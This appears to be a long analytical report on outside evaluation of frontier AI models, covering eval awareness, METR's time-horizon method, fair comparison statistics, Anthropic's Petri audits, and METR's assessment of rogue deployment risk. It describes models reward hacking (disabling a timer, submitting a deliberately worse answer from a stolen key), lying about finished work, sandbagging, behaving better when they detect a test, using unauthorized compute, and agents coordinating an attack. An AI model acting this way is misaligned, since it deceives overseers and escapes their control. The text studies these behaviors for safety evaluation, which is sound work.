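If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for the file containing the grading program. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behavior increased, so at least some of the good behavior had depended on that awareness.

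Hobbhahn gave these figures in November 2025, just before METR began its work on propensity and tampering. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* called for evaluators to see more than a model's answers, because testing from outside was becoming less reliable. The timing and the stated reasons both fit this explanation, making it one of the better ones for the changes of 2026. It explains why evaluators wanted deeper access, but not why they should be outsiders, since a developer's own testers have the same problem.

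#### Accidents

The Hugging Face hack created work for outside groups. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published jointly with METR, covers events from June 26 to July 13. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorized message board. A month later, Apollo Research cited the incident when it argued for embedded evaluators.

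But the hack came too late to have caused METR's November 2025 program or the founding of AVERI. It probably sped up a change that was already under way, and may have made developers more willing to cooperate.

#### Demand from governments

Apollo Research said it opened an office in Washington in June 2026 in response to significantly increased interest from the US government. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and in 2025 it intended each of its main programs to inform governments as well as companies.

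Auditing organizations seem to have made their plans before there was much demand for audits. In 2023, Apollo Research was betting on future regulation. When Brundage launched AVERI, he wrote that demand for audits still had to increase, and AVERI intended to work on that.

#### Money

METR announced its company assessments while it was still asking donors to pay for them, so new funding was not the reason for them. Donations later let METR hire more people, as it acknowledged in its mid-2026 progress report. Apollo Research's conversion gave it access to investors, and the first investment was for its monitoring product. Money affected how much each group could do, and may have been why Apollo Research had to stop its interpretability team's work.

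#### Access

Two METR assessments of Anthropic in 2026 allow a fairly direct comparison of work done with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators. Sixteen days later, METR published what it called a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This work was much deeper because METR could see more.

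The two projects addressed different questions, so access does not account for all of the difference. Still, METR said in 2024 that how much third-party evaluation it did would depend partly on access, and it expanded that work when access improved. Better access explains why METR and Apollo Research could take on so much more of the role in 2026, but not why they wanted it, since they had considered it years earlier.

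### What lab entry did change

Apart from any crowding out, developers' own safety teams produced much of the material that outside groups now examine. Anthropic, for example, wrote the report on sabotage risk that METR reviewed and built the monitoring systems that METR attacked. If developers had not entered the field, outside groups might have had more freedom to do basic research, but they would have had fewer safety claims to check.

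Apollo Research has argued for something close to a division of labor for training runs, in which developers do the research and outsiders check it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, resisted the emphasis on checking. She considered verifying and auditing valuable roles, but worried that people were "putting the cart before the horse". She traced the sudden interest in outside verification to the wave of incidents, the apparent acceleration of AI progress and the resulting calls to slow development.

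Cotra objects that an auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it, and for loss of control usually has neither. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. If she is right, outside groups cannot leave the science to developers and only inspect, because the methods an inspector would need do not exist yet. METR's work on tampering and Apollo Research's work on how scheming arises are attempts to develop those methods.

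## How are models from different companies compared?

An evaluator compares models from several companies by giving each model the same test. It is hard to make sure that a difference in scores comes from the models and not from the testing. An AI agent's score also depends on its harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions) and on elicitation (the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance).

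### Setting up a fair test

The evaluator first decides what the result should show, because the advice in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) depends on the claim. It recommends the strongest setup that a capable user might build if the goal is to show that a model can do something at all. To show that one model is better than another, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.

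The tasks should preferably be new or secret, because a model may have memorized the answers to tasks in its training data. Someone also has to check that the tasks work. Missing files, wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions are common enough that OpenAI advises evaluators to expect them.

The harness is harder to choose, because a shared one may suit one model better than another. GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking exercises when its harness uses compaction, which preserves the important information as a session grows. A harness without compaction would make GPT-5.5 look weaker than it is. Building the best harness for every model and task would avoid this problem, but OpenAI considers that impractical. It suggests using one shared harness or choosing a small set in advance, and gives its own open-source Codex CLI as an example. Other developers might object to that choice, since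 OpenAI's models have probably been trained more with Codex than theirs have.

A fair comparison also has to give each model the same limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit on its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. Such a score measures what a model did within a certain token limit, not the most it could do.

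#### One attempt or three

Suppose Model A succeeds on 30% of single attempts and Model B on 24%. If the evaluator gives B three independent attempts at each task and counts any success, B's rate becomes

1 − 0.76<sup>3</sup> ≈ 56%

B now appears far better than A, although it is less likely to succeed on any single attempt. If A also had three attempts, it would reach about 66%.

The 56% figure assumes that B has a 24% chance of success on every attempt at every task, but a real model's chance varies from task to task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If B always solved the same 24% of tasks and never solved the others, more attempts would not raise its score. An evaluator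 therefore can't reliably convert a one-attempt score into a three-attempt score with a formula, and has to give both models the same number of attempts.

Evaluators then have to review the results. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", a measure of the length of task a model can do, at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. If an evaluator reviewed one company's model this carefully but accepted another's scores without review, the error could easily be larger than the real difference between the models.

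#### How large a difference matters

Suppose that two models attempt 50 tasks each, and one scores 60% and the other 52%. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 percentage points. The observed difference is 8 points, less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that either model is better. To make an 8-point difference equal to two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 300 tasks for each model.

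Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because some tasks are hard for any model. Suppose both models solve 24 of the 50 tasks, the higher-scoring model alone solves 6, and the other alone solves 2. The scores are still 60% and 52%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 5.5 points, which still leaves the 8-point gap inconclusive.

Similar tasks also provide less evidence than unrelated ones. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

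### How comparisons go wrong

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to the finished products. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions on a biology test but refuses half of them at random. It would score 40% and look less capable than a model that can answer only half the questions and refuses none. The scores might be useful for comparing the products as sold, but they would be misleading about the models' underlying abilities. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many results were affected by refusals. Comparisons may also be skewed if one developer gives evaluators a version without safeguards and another does not.

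Comparisons can penalize a company for being more open about its models' reasoning. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' written reasoning to check for deception or for signs that a model recognized it was being tested. If another developer showed them only final answers, they would miss some of the same faults in its models, which would then look safer than OpenAI's.

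Models also differ in how often they recognize a test, so two models could get the same score for honesty, one because it is honest and the other because it noticed the test. Most of the rise in recognition that Hobbhahn reported happened during a single training run of one experimental model. In another, much smaller run, OpenAI and Apollo Research had tried removing examples that mentioned being tested, but recognition still increased.

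Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, by letting it learn that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI accepts that this complicates the good result.

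A test scenario may be convincing to one company's model but not to another's. Apollo Research once wrote a test about a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, and Hobbhahn recalled that the model rejected the premise that an o4 or an o5 existed, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's mistaken assumptions. Changing the scenario for one model makes the comparison less uniform, but leaving it unchanged means that only some models treat the test as real.

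### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known comparison puts models released since 2019 on one scale, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It tries each model on a small practice set to choose a harness, then runs it six times on each task in a larger set. After checking for reward hacking, METR fits a curve:

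p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 8 hours has an 80% time horizon of 2 hours if β = 1, but only 30 minutes if β = 0.5. Models with the same 50% time horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

The estimates rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take it literally, because the model could do nearly every task in the test and METR had few longer ones. GPT-5.4's corrected estimate of about 6 hours falls inside that interval, so the two estimates do not show which company had the better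 model.

#### Sources of error

In its own check of the method, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks mattered most. METR had only about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this excluded a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine.

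The fitted curve can also give strange results. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

The human times are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks because it had no valid timings. They also found that for tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, human time is a poor predictor of difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

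METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in those human times could shift every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would largely cancel out when measuring how fast AI is improving.

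#### New tasks and other measures

METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

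People who use the chart to predict AI's effects on real work need to allow for this difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation was 133 times as long, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Naam derived the longer figure from a different capability index, not a METR test, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that they measure what a newcomer to the project could do.

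The order of the companies can change with the subject, so anyone who publishes a single ranking has to decide how much each subject counts. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Fable led 167 to 164.

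### Comparing how models behave

Time horizons and capability indexes measure what models can do. To find out whether a model would deceive people, an evaluator has to put it in situations where deception would be useful and see how often it deceives them.

Apollo Research's December 2024 tests were an early outside comparison of this kind. They gave six models from four companies a goal and a chance to pursue it by scheming, and five schemed in at least one test. The tests give little idea of how often models would scheme in ordinary use, because some of the instructions pushed the models hard toward their goal and the models are long out of date.

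Apollo Research's larger study with OpenAI followed in September 2025. It looked for covert actions, such as lying about a task or secretly breaking a rule, and tested whether special training would reduce them. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterward. Models from Google and Anthropic also took some covert actions.

The drop in o3's covert behavior from 13% to 0.4% may overstate how much better the model would behave in real use, because some of the alignment training also at least doubled how often it showed awareness of being tested, and that awareness by itself makes covert behavior rarer. OpenAI was also a partner in a study that compared its models with its rivals', although the findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

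### Developers that test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the comparison was not exact, because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy gave a less clear ranking. Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic's models would rank higher if only wrong answers counted, but might not if refusals also counted against them.

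#### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models' behavior, in October 2025. It had already used Petri on its own models and in the collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and a language model called the auditor acts it out with the model under test. The auditor sends messages, makes up tools and their results, and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. Another language model, the judge, then scores the conversation. This replaces much of the work of building test environments and reading transcripts by hand.

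Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models in 111 scenarios. *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 misbehaved least often. Deception was more common in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2. Some models reported harmless conduct as wrongdoing, apparently because the scenario read like a story about a whistleblower.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models on 181 scenarios and took more care in choosing judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each audited every model once per scenario, producing 362 transcripts per model. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then each scored every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. These scores are not all independent, since they come from the same 181 scenarios.

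Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results, and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic actions unasked. Grok 4 stood out for taking such actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic cautions that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave.

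Anthropic also tried to make the tests harder to recognize by rewriting scenarios and adding a classifier that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took fewer unprompted actions. Judging from the transcripts, some seem to have missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more mundane material. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look better behaved because the model overlooks the opportunity to misbehave.

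Some of Anthropic's choices could have affected the ranking. It tested its own and OpenAI's models with extended reasoning turned off to get a wider range of behavior, but does not say whether it did the same for Google's or xAI's. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the two best performers. Including judges from other companies reduces that problem, but Anthropic still had an advantage. It wrote the test and had used it on earlier Claude models, so it had more opportunity than its rivals to find and correct the faults that Petri detects.

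Anthropic later gave control of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, saying it wanted others to see the results as "neutral and credible". By then Petri could use the harness from a real product, and Anthropic had connected it to Bloom, a tool for studying a single behavior in more depth. Britain's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

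### What an outside comparison still adds

Petri weakens the case for having outsiders run routine comparisons of public models. A developer can build a good test, use several companies' models as judges and publish the code so that skeptics can run the test themselves. A developer also has the resources to test many models, whereas METR's checks usually take at least one to two weeks per model. In mid-2026, METR's published series had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

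However, developers can train their models on public scenarios. An outside organization can keep some of its tasks secret from every company, as METR does with about 85% of its time-horizon tasks. It can also choose to test behaviors that make all the developers look bad. A developer that designs a comparison may leave out its own worst fault because it hasn't thought to test for it.

Outside organizations can also test models on tasks from their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of six models on jobs its staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capability index. The judges would otherwise have had to do the work themselves, so they had a good idea of what an acceptable result looked like.

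The strongest reason for an outside comparison is that rivals will not give each other equal access. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform inside the companies, but Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Even if it did, each company would have chosen its own tasks and definition of success. An outsider with similar access to all of them could measure their unreleased models in the same way. METR tried something close to this at four companies in early 2026.

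## What did the first outside assessment of four companies find, and why did it not rank them?

METR concluded in its first Frontier Risk Report that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could plausibly have set up a small operation without anyone's permission, but could not have defended it against a company determined to find it and shut it down. METR did not rank the four companies. Its report was about the industry as a whole, and METR depended on the companies' cooperation to see anything.

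### How METR carried out the assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, which METR called a pilot. The pilot covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including "raw chains of thought", the unedited reasoning that a model writes as it works. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving.

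METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company had decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which came out in May. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR had agreed to give companies that right in some earlier projects, and Anthropic still had a veto over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October 2026.

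The four companies took part voluntarily. Transparency laws in California, New York and the EU apply only once a company starts selling a model to the public, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A company may have a much more powerful model that only its own staff use.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

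#### Means

METR drew on four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In one challenge, agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure, and in another they had to work out how to imitate sunlight.

Agents did best where they could easily check their progress. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents succeeded on some programs that would take a person weeks.

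The models were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. David Rein, the METR researcher who had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating it. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the models may have had slight skill that the test could not detect.

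The agents also did badly at ordinary work that required judgment. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of its four attempts.

#### Motive

METR collected evidence of motive from incidents in companies' published reports, incidents that companies had told it about privately, and cases of cheating in its own tests. It charted these by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to hide this. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

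METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of its attempts. One agent, asked to speed up a program, disabled the timer instead. Another obtained the answer key to its test and submitted a slightly worse answer because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

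The 80% figure is for a single difficult task and is much higher than the rates companies usually report. Cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model.

A model that cheats on a test would not necessarily run agents in secret. The two behaviors may be connected through computing power, which developers usually ration. In one test, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The model noticed that the scoring program would check only its answers, so it looked online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that behaved the same way inside a company might take computing power that nobody had given it.

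This motive is plausible but limited. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The step from borrowing a free model to running an unauthorized group of agents is an extrapolation.

#### Opportunity

Agents inside the companies often had the same permissions as the employee using them, including permission to start jobs on the company's computers. METR found the companies' monitoring uneven, but the best models still needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, which made them easier to monitor.

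Rein thought that Anthropic would probably miss any particular harmful action by a badly misaligned Claude, but would catch the model within days or, at most, weeks. To achieve anything significant, the model would have to take many actions, each of which could get it caught. If each action carried an independent 2% risk of discovery, an agent would have an 82% chance of escaping notice after 10 actions and a 13% chance after 100.

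This is roughly why METR distinguished small rogue deployments from robust ones. It thought agents could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This reassurance could be undermined if one gap in the safeguards hid all of an agent's actions. Unlike in the invented 2% example, the risks would then not be independent, and a hundred actions might be little more dangerous for the agent than ten.

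METR wrote that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity for small deployments, and gave no probability. 80,000 Hours left out "plausibly" when it summarized the finding, which made the finding sound more certain than it was. METR also expected agents to be able to run much more robust deployments within months, so its reassurance applied only to that winter's models.

### What the companies could keep out of the report

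METR disclosed several ways in which the companies could influence what the public learned. The most important was that a company could leave the pilot for any reason before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. Since the private reports came first, a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw.

If companies could leave the assessment without readers knowing, the industry could look safer than it is, even though the findings about the remaining companies would still hold. For example, suppose METR assessed ten companies and four had serious problems. If two of those four left, the public report would show serious problems at two of eight companies, or 25% instead of 40%.

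The companies could also redact or anonymize their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said no company had redacted anything important to those conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and METR acknowledged that its decisions were subjective. It also had "a relatively high bar" for challenging a redaction.

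METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim on its own initiative, when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. That is ordinary good editing, but METR does not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it did not, the report would be slightly too favorable to the companies even though every statement in it was true.

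METR said it made these choices partly because it needed strong working relationships with the companies. One reader of its summary commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

### Did METR have to give up comparison?

METR also "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It described the report as an "industry-level publication", which did not require a ranking. It also had different evidence about each company. Only Anthropic had let a METR researcher attack its monitoring from inside, so METR knew more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about its rivals', and a ranking could have penalized Anthropic for giving that access.

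That imbalance could be fixed. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities there too. If every company allowed a test of the same kind and length, METR would have a better basis for comparing them.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have graded the companies by name, but they rely largely on published material, while METR had inside access to four companies and did not grade them. This suggests a trade-off between getting access and grading companies, though there are too few cases to show that it is necessary. METR does not report that any company made the absence of a ranking a condition of taking part. It also regularly publishes time horizons that compare the companies' public models by name without losing their cooperation, so companies evidently tolerate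 some comparisons, at least of products that anyone can test.

A ranking would have been especially hard to combine with letting companies withdraw unannounced. The company that expected to come last would have the most reason to leave. If it left, the next-worst company would then be last and face the same choice. METR could discourage this by announcing at the start who had joined, because people would then notice a withdrawal and suspect the reason. But a company worried about its ranking might then decline to join.

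METR could also compare particular practices without scoring companies overall, as 80,000 Hours did in its discussion of the report. It said that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours did not know of one at Meta. A comparison like this is useful to the public, and a company can see from it exactly what to change. Making one also requires less judgment than deciding which company is safest.

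METR defended the pilot by saying it involved more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. It stood by its conclusions and called the pilot "an excellent step forward", but admitted that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. It wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

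This is a good defense of the main finding, which all four companies found unwelcome and none could block. It is a weaker defense of the report as a guide to any one company. A government would have learned little from the report about which developer most urgently needed to improve its safeguards.

### The second round

In May, METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. METR now lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October. The dates match its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 for that assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has not named any other participant. The second round therefore seems to have covered one company and one question, rather than repeating the four-company study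 of rogue deployments.

The work at Anthropic was more intensive than a typical test of a model. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

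METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

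That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, that would mean it would be improving them only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

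AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower because it mostly concerned tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could be slower.

#### More access, but less to publish

METR saw more at Anthropic than it had in the spring, but readers could check less of what it found because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. METR could still share those conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Under its agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

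This is better than an undisclosed redaction, but readers still cannot judge the evidence themselves. A second opinion would be most useful where the evidence is ambiguous, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps less than a year away. Most people will have to rely on METR's judgment to assess whether that is reasonable, because they cannot see most of the best evidence. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk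 Report* (2026), published the same day.

### What METR proposes to do next

METR has since published a proposal for how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence about loss of control. The proposal has three parts, which METR calls alignment, control and AI R&D acceleration.

For alignment, METR would analyze incidents inside a company and ask whether training might be hiding signs of something worse. For control, METR would ask whether the company's agents could do serious harm without getting caught. For acceleration, METR would measure how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, as it had just done at Anthropic.

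The pilot assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment at the time. Studying acceleration would help show how long its finding was likely to hold, and studying training could reveal whether the agents' apparent lack of motive was genuine.

The proposal would put more emphasis on evidence that outsiders can use. Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report, argued in September that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie but, as far as possible, not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would let scientists outside the companies form their own views and expose evaluators who were careless or too friendly to a developer. If several companies published evidence on the same questions, readers could compare the companies without METR ranking them.

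Participation would still be voluntary, and companies would still want to redact some of their evidence. Cotra notes that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. She wants companies to copy each other's safety methods. But Anthropic redacted its evidence on acceleration because it did not want to help competitors build AI faster. A company could probably publish a good way to monitor its agents without giving rivals much of that help, but evidence about what speeds up its research is harder to share, and METR's third question depends on that evidence.

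## How do outsiders audit a company's safety claims?

Outside auditors work out what would be true if a company's safety claim were false, then look for evidence of that. What they can find depends on how precise the claim is and how much the company lets them see. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews exposed weak arguments and led Anthropic to correct an answer about how it had trained its models. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research staff investigated the Hugging Face hack and established in detail what OpenAI's agents had done. Neither the reviews nor the investigation could reliably have caught a company that set out to deceive the auditors.

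### One claim, step by step

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later take on. One supporting claim was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers this claim in enough detail to illustrate each step of an audit, including one that METR mostly had to skip.

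An auditor first has to know exactly what the claim rules out. METR thought the word "complex" was too vague and suggested stating the length of the longest task the model could complete while hiding its reasoning. Anthropic could have said, for instance, that Opus 4 could not sabotage an hour-long experiment without leaving clear evidence.

The auditor next decides what would show that the claim is false. For the hour-long version of the claim, this would be a series of successful sabotage attempts that left no clear evidence. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical to its argument, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion.

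METR's main objection was that a model could be bad at complex deception and still hide a dangerous goal, because leaving the goal out of its written reasoning may take no planning. Reinforcement learning could make this omission a habit, especially if the developer had penalized alarming passages in the reasoning. Anthropic's claim could therefore be true but less reassuring than the company thought.

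Anthropic then gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and answers to METR's questions. METR also sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not directly penalized the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.

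In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR had less success in checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one when it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the checklist, which is weak evidence about the rest of the company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

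#### Looking for counterexamples

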